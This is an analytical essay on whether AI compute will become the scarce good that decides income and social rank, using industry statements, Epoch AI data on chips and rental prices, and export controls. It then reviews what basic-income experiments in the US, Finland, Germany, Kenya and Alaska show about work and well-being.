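The best-known version comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In March 2024 he called compute "the currency of the future" and perhaps the world's most precious commodity (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Sam Altman*). Six months later he warned in an essay that without enough infrastructure, AI would become mostly a tool for the rich and people would fight wars over it (Axios, *Altman's hazy AI utopia*, 2024).

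In March 2026, Altman told a conference that if OpenAI runs short of compute, either the price will rise until mainly rich people can pay it, or society will have to decide centrally what to use compute for, which he thinks almost always goes badly. He said this to argue for building more data centers, not to forecast a shortage, and his solution is to "flood the market" (Rev transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*). OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion because it charges for AI by usage and needs investors to pay for its data centers.

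In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told Key Context that there won't be enough compute in the world to meet demand. He would like every person to have a dedicated GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI, but he thinks the industry is heading for something like 10 to 50 million, which is one for every 160 to 800 people.

Economists have argued for separate parts of the thesis. Restrepo's model supports the part about income but doesn't include contests. Trammell told Patel that people who already have every comfort may still want wealth for political, philosophical or religious influence, and that this can turn into an arms race over what society looks like. He didn't say that compute would decide the race. Patel came closer to saying so. He suggested that the future may belong to people or firms with an insatiable appetite for whatever resource matters most, and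 named compute as the obvious candidate.

### From cheap goods to compute

Altman wants intelligence to become "too cheap to meter", a goal he took from the energy industry, which he admitted didn't quite achieve it. The first step of the argument requires only that food, clothing, medicine and similar goods take up a small part of most people's income. Expensive land or energy could prevent that, as could having no income. If it does happen, people will have less reason to compete for ordinary goods and more reason to compete for things factories can't make more of.

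The second step is that compute is unusually versatile. A firm that owns an oil well has to sell the oil and hire people before it can do anything else. With AGI, a firm could switch the same chips between keeping its accounts, searching for a better battery and writing a personal letter to every voter. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, reports that new startups are already avoiding large staffs and spending heavily on computing power instead. Altman met entrepreneurs in India who wanted a "zero person" startup, in which they would write one prompt and go on vacation, though this was an ambition rather than a working company.

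One objection is that compute is often only one link in a chain. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Chad Jones (2026) observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Growth speeds up only after machines take over the vast majority of these weak links. On this view, even unlimited free software would make the United States only about 2 percent richer, because software is about 2 percent of the economy and the rest of the economy would still limit production. AGI would by definition remove the links that consist of human thought, but drug trials would still take months.

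How much a unit of compute can do also depends on the software it runs. Altman said the cost of getting the same answer to a hard problem fell about a thousandfold between OpenAI's first reasoning model and its GPT-5.4, in roughly 16 months. A firm with one chip and the newer model could outdo a firm with hundreds of chips and the older one. The amount of compute matters most when everyone has similar software.

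Altman expects compute to become the scarce good. He compares deep learning, the method behind current AI, to the transistor, which was hard to discover but soon became common knowledge. He thinks the principles of AI will one day fit on a T-shirt, and that companies may then differ most in how much infrastructure they have. If the best methods stay secret instead, they might be the scarce good.

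### Finite but not necessarily valuable

Altman has also given an example of the third step. In a blog post quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman says scaling up compute is the "literal key"*, he wrote that with 10 gigawatts of compute, AI might find a cure for cancer or tutor every student on earth. With too little compute, people would have to choose. OpenAI has already faced smaller choices of this kind. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman told Stratechery that a shortage of compute was one reason the company had to narrow its focus, which included canceling its video generator Sora.

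Seawater is finite, but a resource is valuable only if one more unit of it would be useful. For decades, the usefulness of one more unit of computing fell very quickly. Moore's law is usually described as a success, with chips getting better for the same price, but Trammell offered Patel a "pessimistic framing" in which the value of computation halves every 18 months because people are running out of uses for it.

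When the price of computing falls, total spending on it rises only if people buy enough extra to make up for the lower price. If the price halves and people buy 60 percent more, spending falls by 20 percent. Patel cited a finding by Jones that the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen, even though the number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold. On that record, compute looks like one of the goods least likely to become scarce.

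AI Directory's *Economists debate how much AI is boosting US GDP* cites an estimate by Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey that American spending on AI compute rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, or from about 0.1 percent of GDP to about 0.7 percent. Over the same period, the price of getting an answer from an AI system fell by 94 percent. People and firms responded to the lower price by spending about six times as much on compute, though part of that money went into building for future demand, which may not arrive. Patel added that an H100, a widely used AI chip, costs more to rent than it did three years ago, although better chips now exist.

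AGI could make the change permanent, as the earlier example of a bookkeeper and a plumber shows. When AI could do only the bookkeeping, increasing compute from 95 units to 995 reduced the value of each unit by 69 percent, because having only one plumber limited output. Once AI could do both jobs, the same increase left the value of a unit unchanged. The long fall in the value of computing happened while computers needed people to do the rest of the work, so it is weak evidence about an economy in which they don't. However, land or some other fixed resource could still limit output as the plumber did.

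In that economy, compute could earn almost all income even if people had far more of it than they do today. It would be scarce only in the sense that another unit would still be worth paying for.

### Contests

The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the idea of positional goods, whose value depends on having more of them than others have, in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Economic growth can give everyone a better car, but it can't put everyone in the top tenth of applicants for a job. If all the applicants get another degree, they spend years studying and their ranking doesn't change. Hirsch compared this to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better.

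Compute becomes positional when people use it against one another, as they might in a lawsuit, an election campaign, a patent race or a stock trade. But if AI finds a drug that cures a patient, it doesn't matter to the patient how much compute the neighbors have.

In the simplest model of such a contest, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total compute used. If one side has ten units and the other has one, the stronger side wins 10 times in 11, or 91 percent of the time. If both sides get a thousand times more, the stronger side still wins 91 percent of the time. Flooding the market, as Altman proposes, may let the weaker side afford any machine-made product it likes, but it wouldn't improve that side's chance of winning.

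Contests could also keep total spending on compute high, however cheap each unit became. Suppose two equal rivals compete for a prize worth $100 million. Each does best to spend $25 million on compute, because beyond that point another dollar adds less than a dollar to its expected winnings. If compute became a thousand times cheaper, each rival would still spend $25 million, but would buy a thousand times more compute and still have an even chance of winning. Spending on ordinary uses can shrink once people have enough, but in a contest each side has to keep up with the other.

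Not all real contests follow this model. The table shows how often the side with ten times as much compute wins under two other assumptions.

| | 10 units against 1 | 10,000 units against 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the share of compute counts | 91% | 91% |
| Each side also has other strengths worth 100 units | 52% | 90% |
| More compute brings each side closer to a limit on how well it can do | 90% | 52% |

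In the second row, each side also has something like a good reputation or loyal supporters, which counts as much as 100 units of compute. These strengths nearly decide the contest when compute is scarce but hardly matter when it is abundant. Rank would therefore depend more on compute as compute became more plentiful.

The third row assumes that a side with *x* units performs at *x*/(*x* + 100) of the best possible level. Both sides end up close to that level, so the richer one gains little from its extra compute, and Altman's remedy would work. Many lawsuits are probably like this, because the facts and the law limit how good an argument can be. Advertising is probably closer to the first row, since an advertiser mainly has to be more noticeable than its competitors.

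The rules of a contest can also limit the advantage that compute gives. Universities can hold exams in rooms without computers, and governments can cap campaign spending. The fifth step of the argument is true only if a lot of social position would depend on contests that people can win with compute, and nobody knows how much would.

### Things that might be scarcer

A power shortage also limits compute, but it changes who gets the income. If chips are plentiful and power is not, the owner of a power station can charge more, while the owner of the chips may barely cover their cost. Altman said at the BlackRock conference that the limiting item at any given time might be turbines, voltage transformers or memory factories, and that more skilled tradespeople would speed up all of them. He also said he was "hoping for a miracle" in energy efficiency to give the industry time to build. Compute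 therefore has several groups of owners, and the group with the tightest supply will do best.

Land is more likely than compute to be permanently scarce. AI could design a thousand beautiful houses, but they wouldn't all fit on the same beach. Someone with a lot of compute who wanted to live there would still have to persuade an owner to sell.

Human attention limits what compute can achieve through persuasion. Serious Insights' *Intelligence Too Cheap to Meter* quotes Altman as saying that attention "remains like this very limited thing" even in a world of abundance. A campaign with ten times as much compute can write ten times as many messages, but voters have no more time to read them. The advantage might then go to whoever decides which messages reach people, or to anyone people already trust.

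Political office may be compute's strongest rival as the scarce good. A country has one president at a time, and only a government can grant citizenship or permission to build a data center. Trammell told Patel that he thinks the rules reserving jobs such as legislator or judge for humans are transitional, because political systems run by AI would be more efficient and would tend to outcompete the rest. He may be right in the long run, but until then a government that controls the police and the courts can tax a data center, regulate it or take it over, and the owner can't simply do the same in return. Compute could still help someone win office, so the same people might end up with both.

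### Is compute a kind of money?

Altman's phrase "currency of the future" is misleading if taken literally. People use money to make payments, state prices and save, and compute isn't well suited to any of these uses.

Few landlords would accept rent in hours of chip time, but some businesses do take compute as payment. Default State's *The Financialization of Compute* describes a startup that gave up part of its equity in exchange for AI usage. The startup presumably wanted to use the compute itself, so the deal is closer to barter than to using compute as money.

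Compute would also be an awkward unit for prices because it isn't uniform. Chips differ in speed and memory, and the value of an hour on the same chip can depend on where the chip is and how it connects to others. Cloud credits are easier to divide and count, but cloud companies generally won't accept each other's credits.

Saving is the biggest problem. Nobody can store an unused hour of chip time, and chips wear out and become obsolete. If the price of AI answers fell by another 94 percent over two years, a voucher for $1,000 worth of answers at the initial price would be worth only $60 at the end.

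People sometimes use imperfect substitutes when ordinary money is hard to use. In the 2000s, many Kenyans without bank accounts paid one another in mobile phone minutes. A country with a stable currency and working banks has little reason to use compute as money. Compute is more like oil, since businesses want it for what it can do and people can get very rich by owning it.

Money is useful only if somebody agrees to take it, but someone with compute and a good model can get work done without a seller's agreement. Someone with only money needs an owner of compute who is willing to sell.

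### When compute would matter separately from wealth

Suppose two rivals are in a contest, and one owns $10 million worth of chips while the other owns $10 million worth of farmland. If anyone can rent compute at the market price, the landowner can sell the land or borrow against it to rent as much compute as the chip owner uses, so each has an even chance of winning. Inequality of compute is then just inequality of wealth, and owning chips gives no more advantage than owning other assets of the same value.

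Ownership would still affect who became wealthy. If the price of compute rose, the chip owner would get richer and the farmer wouldn't, as with any asset whose price rises. For the same reason, giving everyone a share of compute would be much like giving them cash if they could freely sell it.

If the companies with spare compute will sell the farmer only a tenth of what the chip owner uses, whatever the farmer offers, the farmer's chance falls to 9 percent, although the two are equally rich. Compute has then become a source of rank separate from wealth. That requires a firm or a state to ration it by something other than price. An ordinary shortage isn't enough, because it would raise the price for both of them.

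OpenAI rations compute in this way among its own staff. Brockman told Key Context that every team has people whose productivity depends directly on how much compute they have, and that the company's most intense conversations are about who gets it. Managers decide, so researchers can't outbid each other for it. The fifth step of the argument is therefore almost literally true inside the company. Brockman expects the rest of the world to face similar decisions about which problems deserve the largest data centers, but he didn't explain why compute wouldn't be allocated by markets, as most things are.

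A person can control compute by owning chips, renting time on them, or reserving capacity in advance, and can have one of these without the others. An owner can use the chips without asking a cloud company, but still needs electricity and a good model to run. A customer who rents time needs only money, unless someone else has already reserved the capacity. Altman said that large Indian companies wanted to know how much capacity they could buy and how long they could reserve it, and wouldn't let him leave the room until he agreed.

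Permission to use the strongest models is harder to buy. Since February 2026, OpenAI has talked publicly about a program called Trusted Access for Cyber. Brockman told Stratechery that it aims to give people who defend computer systems the most capable models before attackers have anything similar. A hospital's security team could then have access that a much richer stranger couldn't buy.

Permission to use a newer model could matter more than the amount of compute a person has. If the newer model needs only a thousandth of the compute to do the same work, as in Altman's comparison, one unit of compute running it does as much as a thousand units running the older model. In the simple contest, a person with one unit and the newer model would beat a rival with ten units and the older model 99 percent of the time.

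The advantage would last only until the rival got a similar model. Brockman calls this period the "Defender's Window" and expects attackers to have the same capabilities eventually. He also thinks it's important that a few labs don't keep such models to themselves forever. If they did, or if governments forced them to, access to compute could become a lasting privilege that money alone couldn't buy.

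## Who controls compute today, and is it scarce?

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the world's AI chips had about as much computing power as 20 million H100s, or one for every 410 people. The equivalent of about 16 million were running. Both figures are already within Brockman's range of 10 to 50 million GPUs, though companies own nearly all of the chips.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses financial reports, company statements and press coverage to estimate how many chips the main designers have sold. It then converts these totals into H100-equivalents, based on how many simple operations each chip can do per second. Google's seventh-generation TPU does about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million. The conversion uses the chips' rated speeds. The typical estimate could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

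The world's stock of AI compute tripled during 2025. According to Epoch AI, the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. If that pace held through 2026, the stock would reach about 53 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year.

### Owners and tenants

Five American companies owned 71 percent of this compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. The table shows compute in millions of H100-equivalents. Its figures for owners come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) and a summary of the same data on longform.social, and its figures for users come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

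| | Owned | Used by its own leading AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 | 1.6 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | no estimate |
| Amazon | 2.5 | no estimate |
| Meta | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Oracle | 1 | no estimate |
| OpenAI | very little | 1.7 |
| Anthropic | very little | 1.2 |

OpenAI probably used more compute than any other AI developer but owned almost none of it. It rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. Anthropic rents from Amazon and from Google, which competes with it, and more recently from SpaceX, which has its own AI lab.

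So the two companies are more like the landowner who has to rent compute than the rival who owns chips, and so far they have had enough money to rent it. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At this level, access to compute depends mostly on access to money, including other people's. But companies that rent chips still run the risk that an owner who also builds AI could decide to keep them.

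Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, though that estimate uses a different method and leaves out smuggled chips and compute that Chinese firms rent abroad.

A country can host part of the industry without its own companies running it, and its companies can run parts located abroad. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) lists companies based in Switzerland in nine positions in the supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese firms hold one position, while Vietnam hosts four. Liu and Turobov caution that neither hosting an activity nor being home to the company that runs it gives a government control by itself.

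Chip supply depends on even fewer firms. Nvidia designed the chips that provide over 66 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Three companies make most of the fast memory they use, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. In late 2025, memory was probably the tightest constraint on supply. An executive at Micron, one of the three memory makers, said he had not seen such a gap between demand and supply in 25 years.

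### Dearer chips, cheaper answers

Patel's claim that an H100 costs more to rent than it did three years ago is only partly right. According to IntuitionLabs, rents fell sharply between the chip's cloud launch in 2023 and late 2025. Amazon cut its price by about 44 percent in June 2025. Customers who paid a big cloud company's list price in 2023 probably paid more than customers do today.

But rents have risen since. The hourly price of a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. By mid-October 2026, customers of smaller cloud companies were paying $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53, as EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge* (2026) reports. Prices also swing widely. On one trading platform, the H100 price went from $2.69 in early August to $3.28 a month later, according to the Korean news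 site iNews24 (2026).

Old chips normally lose value when better ones come out. Albrecht thought AI hardware might plausibly lose 30 percent of its value a year, and the investor Michael Burry has accused big technology companies of overstating their profits by overestimating how long chips last. But the rental price of the H100, which went on sale in 2022, rose in 2026. This is evidence against both Albrecht's estimate and Burry's accusation, though it covers only one chip in one year.

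The cost of getting an answer of a given quality from an AI model has kept falling. Epoch AI estimates that it falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level of ability required.

Chip rents can rise while the cost of each answer falls, because chips are rented by the hour and now produce more in that hour. Suppose an H100 rents for $1.70 an hour and produces 1,000 answers in that time, so each answer costs 0.17 cents. A year later the rent is $2.74, but a smaller model gives equally good answers, so the same chip produces 10,000 an hour. Each answer now costs 0.027 cents, 84 percent less, although the rent has risen 61 percent.

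If each chip can produce ten times as many answers as before, whether its rent rises depends on how many more answers people want. If they wanted only twice as many, they would need a fifth of the chips and rents would collapse. In 2026 they seem to have wanted far more than ten times as many, including answers to harder questions that nobody would have paid to ask before.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares growth in the supply of and demand for tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models read and write. The number of tokens the world's chips could produce with a given model is growing about 3.4-fold a year, while the number people use is growing about tenfold. If both trends continued, demand would almost triple relative to supply every year.

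The same analysis finds no general shortage yet. It estimates that if the newest Nvidia chips, about 40 percent of world supply, all ran the large Chinese model Kimi K2.6, they could generate 20 billion tokens a second on short requests. That is about four times as many as the whole world was processing. On the long documents and code that AI agents work through, they could generate only 500 million tokens a second. If every programmer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Apple or Meta, programmers alone might want up to 4 billion tokens a second. Epoch calls these figures highly uncertain, partly because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind today's demand are.

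Epoch expects people who need the best models to pay more for them, while everyone else moves to smaller models that soon match what the best models could do before. Poorer users would keep getting more capable AI, but later than richer users.

Some of the demand for compute could also disappear. AI infrastructure investment reached $318 billion in 2025, and the research firm IDC forecasts more than $1 trillion by 2029, as quoted in chipbriefing's *Weekly*. The five big owners were on course to spend more on equipment in the third quarter of 2026 than their businesses brought in, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If lenders and investors cut back their funding, rents could fall quickly even if people still had uses for compute.

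### Access that money doesn't buy

Most people first notice that compute is scarce when they reach a usage limit on an AI service. Anthropic introduced weekly limits in August 2025, saying that a few heavy users were running its model around the clock, and GitHub temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers for its coding assistant, according to SuperDataScience. Such limits exist largely because subscribers pay a flat monthly price. Users who want more can often buy it, for example by upgrading from OpenAI's $20 subscription to the $200 one.

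In early 2026, some buyers couldn't get compute at the going price. SemiAnalysis found that every type of chip rented by the hour had sold out, and that customers who had them wouldn't give them up even after prices rose. At least until contract prices caught up, a buyer was better off having reserved chips months earlier than having cash on hand.

Export controls are a much stronger case. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023 and again in April 2025, then loosened them. A Chinese internet company with billions to spend has therefore been unable to legally buy chips that a smaller American firm can order. This rationing by nationality fits the thesis's claim that compute could become a source of rank separate from wealth.

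Despite export controls, smugglers have brought many chips into China. Epoch AI's middle estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute there, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites a separate estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025.

Beijing also limits imports. In November 2026, about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large shipments, according to a Reuters report that Crawford (2026) discusses in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*. An H200's rated speed is about the same as an H100's, so those chips equal roughly half of the computing power Chinese companies owned a year earlier. The think tank IFP argues that while factories are full, every H200 made for China deprives the United States of more computing power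 than it gives China, because the same production lines could have made newer chips.

AI companies can also withhold the models themselves. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), the independent tester Artificial Analysis put Google's new model at the top of its index on October 28, when only selected users had access to it. But by November 17, it ranked two publicly available models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, first and second. Companies also use some of their strongest models only internally, and outsiders can't measure how far ahead those are.

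Open models limit how long such a lead can matter. In May 2026 the best of them, Kimi K2.6, scored close to what OpenAI's GPT-5 had achieved on Epoch's index the previous August, a lag of about nine months. Its maker charged $4 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's newest model cost 7.5 times as much.

Running a free model still takes chips. Kimi K2.6 takes up about 500 gigabytes even when compressed, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a private copy needs at least seven H100s, which rent for about $19 an hour at October prices. Most people will use a copy that someone else runs. Open models therefore weaken a company's power to decide who may use a good model, but they don't help people who can't afford the compute to run one.

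### Factories, power and voters

CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) concludes that chip production became the binding limit on new compute in 2026. TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion that year, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, but a new factory takes years to build.

Electricity could become the limit on compute. One AI chip draws about 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven running continuously, and by late 2025 AI data centers had tens of gigawatts of capacity, comparable to New York State's peak power demand. The work chips do per watt grows about 40 percent a year, but the work they do per dollar grows at nearly the same rate, so each dollar spent on chips still adds about as much demand for power as before.

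Compute Forecast's *US Midterms 2026, Part 1* (2026) lists local opposition among the new political risks to American data center projects. On November 3, 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centers, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents of data centers complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

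Smith's hope for human wages depends partly on laws that keep land and energy from data centers, and these voters have begun to pass some for other reasons. Developers can still build in the next county or another country, so laws in a few dozen towns are unlikely to reduce the world's compute by much. Where such laws do limit construction, they make existing data centers more valuable.

Governments could also provide compute to people whom the market leaves out, but public machines are small. Britain's Isambard-AI opened to researchers in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, and JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Germany, has about 24,000. Together they have about 0.6 percent as much compute as Google owns. Governments and universities hold a shrinking share of the world's AI supercomputing as companies' share grows, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).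 CNAS warns that rising prices could shut out researchers altogether.

### How much of the thesis this supports

Compute is scarce today in the sense that matters for the thesis, because people will pay more for another hour of it than they would a year ago, even though the supply has grown greatly. For decades before this, computing lost value as it became more plentiful. The reversal has lasted only about a year, and slow factory construction could explain it as well as any lasting change. If rents stay high after the new factories open, the case for lasting scarcity will be much stronger.

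The owners of compute are far from receiving most of the world's income. The $318 billion invested in 2025 was about 0.3 percent of world output, and most income still goes to people for their work. These figures cannot show what would happen once AI did that work instead.

The evidence on compute and social position is about companies and countries. Export controls have held back Chinese firms that could afford to buy compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic have risen by renting it at enormous scale. A bigger AI budget may help an individual with a job application or a lawsuit, but nobody has measured whether it improves their position relative to others, as the thesis predicts.

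## What do basic-income experiments show?

If wages collapsed, people who own neither chips nor shares would need another source of income. The best-known proposal is a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, without conditions. No country pays one large enough to live on, but charities and governments have tried smaller versions, and economists have compared the recipients with similar people who got little or nothing. Most of these economists wanted to know whether people with a guaranteed income would stop working. They also recorded what people bought, how they used their time and whether they felt better. These findings may matter more if little paid work is left.

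### A thousand dollars a month

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a randomized trial known as the OpenResearch study. From November 2020 to October 2023, two charities in Texas and Illinois paid 1,000 randomly chosen people $1,000 a month, while a comparison group of 2,000 got $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40, and most were poor. Their households had lived on about $29,900 a year, so the larger payment raised household income by about 40 percent.

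According to the September 2025 revision of the paper, the payments lowered employment by 3.9 percentage points. Recipients worked an average of 1.4 fewer hours a week, about 5 percent less, and their partners cut back by about as much. Recipients' own income, excluding the payments, was about $1,800 a year lower than the comparison group's. Household income other than the payments fell by 29 cents for each dollar received.

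The employment figure is less certain than the one for hours. Surveys alone show a drop of 2.2 percentage points, while employers' reports to state agencies, which miss gig work, show a drop of 6.6. The paper's first version, which OpenResearch summarizes in *NBER Working Paper*, put the drop at 2.0. The revised estimate combines surveys and employers' reports, and its margin of error allows for a drop of anywhere from about 0.6 to 7.2 points.

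Recipients used most of their extra free time for leisure. There was little sign of the better jobs, retraining or new businesses that supporters of cash payments had hoped for. Spells without a job lasted 8.6 months on average instead of 7.8, but the jobs that followed were no better, and Vivalt and colleagues can rule out a wage gain of more than 60 cents an hour. Recipients showed more interest in starting a business, but hardly more of them did so. Those in their twenties may have studied more, though the evidence for this is weak.

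Recorded spending rose by about $300 a month, only a third of the payment, and most of the increase went on everyday things such as food, transport and phone bills. But recipients did not end up wealthier than the comparison group, so the surveys probably missed much of what they bought. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) found that parents spent more on their children and supervised them more closely, but the children did no better at school.

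In the first year, recipients were more satisfied with their lives than the comparison group. By the second year the difference was too small to distinguish from zero, and it remained so. Stress and mental health also improved in the first year, but those gains faded too. Physical health did not improve, even in blood tests. If the study had ended after a year, it would have looked like a success, which is a reason to be careful with shorter trials.

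The United States has had many smaller pilots, and on average they look better for employment. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), by Kevin Corinth and Hannah Mayhew of the American Enterprise Institute, counts at least 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 that assigned people at random and published employment results, the payments raised employment by 0.8 percentage points on average. But 26 of the 30 paid fewer than 500 people. Suppose a pilot compares 100 recipients with 100 non-recipients, and the money has no effect on a typical employment rate of 60 percent. There is still nearly a one in three chance that the two groups' employment rates will differ by 7 points or more. Many pilots were also less generous. One in Chelsea, Massachusetts, paid $400 a month for nine months and had no clear effect on work.

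### The same money without the conditions

In a trial in 2017 and 2018, Finland gave 2,000 unemployed people a monthly basic income equal to the minimum unemployment benefit, while others stayed on the ordinary benefit. Recipients were no richer than before while unemployed, but they could keep the money if they found a job, and they no longer had to look for one.

Losing benefits can make a job hardly worth taking. For example, someone who takes a job paying €2,000 a month, pays €400 in tax and loses €600 in benefits is better off by only €1,000, or half the wage. The Finnish trial reduced the share of the wage lost this way by 23 percentage points for full-time jobs, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Finnish Basic Income Experiment*. VATT, the institute behind the research, calls that a bigger improvement than any realistic national policy could provide in *The Finnish basic income experiment*.

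*Removing Welfare Traps* (Verho, Kanninen and Hämäläinen, 2021) found minor effects on employment at best. The number of days people worked in the first year did not detectably change, despite the better incentives. Many recipients kept using the public employment services although they no longer had to, so dropping the duty to search did not make them give up. Poor health, outdated skills or a lack of suitable jobs may have kept people unemployed, and a basic income changes none of these.

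### Germans who kept their jobs and felt better

The German pilot gave people much more money. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) followed 107 people who got €1,200 a month for three years from June 2021, and 1,580 who got only small survey fees. All were 21 to 40 years old, lived alone at the start and took home between €1,100 and €2,600 a month. The payment raised recipients' incomes by 46 to 110 percent.

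Employment stayed practically the same in both groups. About 3 percent of recipients moved from full-time to part-time work, and average hours fell by 1.3 a week, though both changes could be due to chance. The state collected about €94 a month less in taxes and social insurance from each recipient. If the government had paid for the scheme, each euro of basic income would have cost it about €1.08.

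The German and American results on work are compatible, though they look contradictory. The German pilot had only 107 recipients, so its results are consistent with a fall in employment of 5 percentage points, which is larger than the American estimate. Hours fell by almost the same amount in both countries.

The results on well-being conflict. In *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency*, Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025) combine mental health, life satisfaction and a sense of purpose into one index. The German payments raised this index by 0.38 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the comparison group to above about 65 percent of it. In the American study, the effect on mental health was at most 0.028 standard deviations.

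The German gains also lasted. The March 2026 update of the paper includes a survey taken 18 months after the last payment, when the index was still 0.36 standard deviations higher. Recipients did get used to the money, and their extra satisfaction with their income roughly halved over the three years. But they had also changed how they used their money and time, saving about €450 a month more than the comparison group, giving about €90 a month more to charity, family and friends, and spending 1.3 more hours a week with friends. They may also have slept longer.

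### Paying everyone in a village or a state

In Finland, Germany and the United States, the recipients lived among people who got no extra money. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in rural Kenya in which the charity GiveDirectly paid every adult in whole villages. These villages were very poor, and 85 percent of households had gone hungry in the previous year.

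- In 44 villages, each adult gets $0.75 a day for 12 years, enough for basic needs such as staple food.
- In 80 villages, each adult got the same amount for two years.
- In 71 villages, each adult got about $500, nearly all at once.
- Another 100 villages got nothing, for comparison.

The published results come from late 2019 and early 2020, when adults in all the paid villages had received roughly the same amount. In the villages with 12-year payments, people worked as many hours in total as in the comparison villages, but they did less farm work for wages and spent more time on their own businesses. There were 25 percent more businesses outside farming, mostly shops, and those businesses' net revenue had nearly doubled. People ate more protein, and fewer reported depression.

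Businesses gained less in villages with two-year payments than in those with 12-year payments, although the statistical evidence is borderline. If the difference is real, people acted on the income they expected as well as on the money they had. The lump sum did about as much for business as the 12-year payments, probably because people could buy stock and equipment at once. But it did less for mental health, perhaps because no more money was coming if a business failed.

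Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2019 it was $1,606, or about $134 a month. Bernhard and colleagues report that the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found the dividend had no effect on employment but raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. When everyone gets a payment, shops and restaurants sell more and need more staff, which may make up for the people who work less. The new businesses in Kenya fit this explanation. The dividend may also be too small to lead many people to leave a job.

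### Lottery winners

Lottery prizes can be far larger than any experimental payment, and winners keep them for good. Vivalt and colleagues compare the OpenResearch recipients with winners in three lottery studies. They judge that the recipients cut back on work somewhat more than winners in an early American study by Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote and a Swedish study by Cesarini and colleagues. Winners in a later American study by Golosov and colleagues cut back more than the recipients, and roughly half of that reduction came from people stopping work entirely. High earners cut back more than low earners, as they did among the OpenResearch recipients.

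Comparing a prize with a monthly payment requires an assumption about how people spread money over time, and economists usually assume that people make a windfall last for the rest of their lives. Recipients in the OpenResearch study instead used up nearly all of the extra $950 a month during the three years, by spending more or earning less. Under the usual assumption, a 30-year-old would have used only about $95 a month and saved the rest. A permanent payment of the same size might therefore affect work less than the usual theory predicts. It could still have a larger effect than a temporary one, because recipients of a temporary payment know they will need a job again. The OpenResearch recipients did more to look for work in the final year.

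The evidence on lottery winners' well-being is mixed. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini found a lasting rise in life satisfaction among Swedish winners but no effect on their mental health. So people don't always get used to having more money. Still, the results of the German experiment are more favorable than most of the lottery evidence.

### Why the results differ

| | Payment | Size of the payment | Duration | Recipients | Effect on work |
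|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and Illinois | $1,000 a month | 40% of household income | 3 years | Scattered, mostly poor | Employment down 3.9 points |
| Finland | Same as minimum benefit | Nothing extra while unemployed | 2 years | Scattered, unemployed | No clear change in days worked |
| Germany | €1,200 a month | 46–110% of income | 3 years | Scattered, living alone | Employment down 0.3 points |
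| Kenya | $0.75 a day | About 15% of village spending | 12 years | All adults in a village | Same total hours |
| Alaska | $1,606 a year (2019) | Varies by household | Permanent | All residents | No effect on employment |

No study has examined payments that are large, permanent and universal. The large payments in the United States and Germany went to scattered individuals for three years. Alaska's dividend is permanent and goes to everyone, but it is small.

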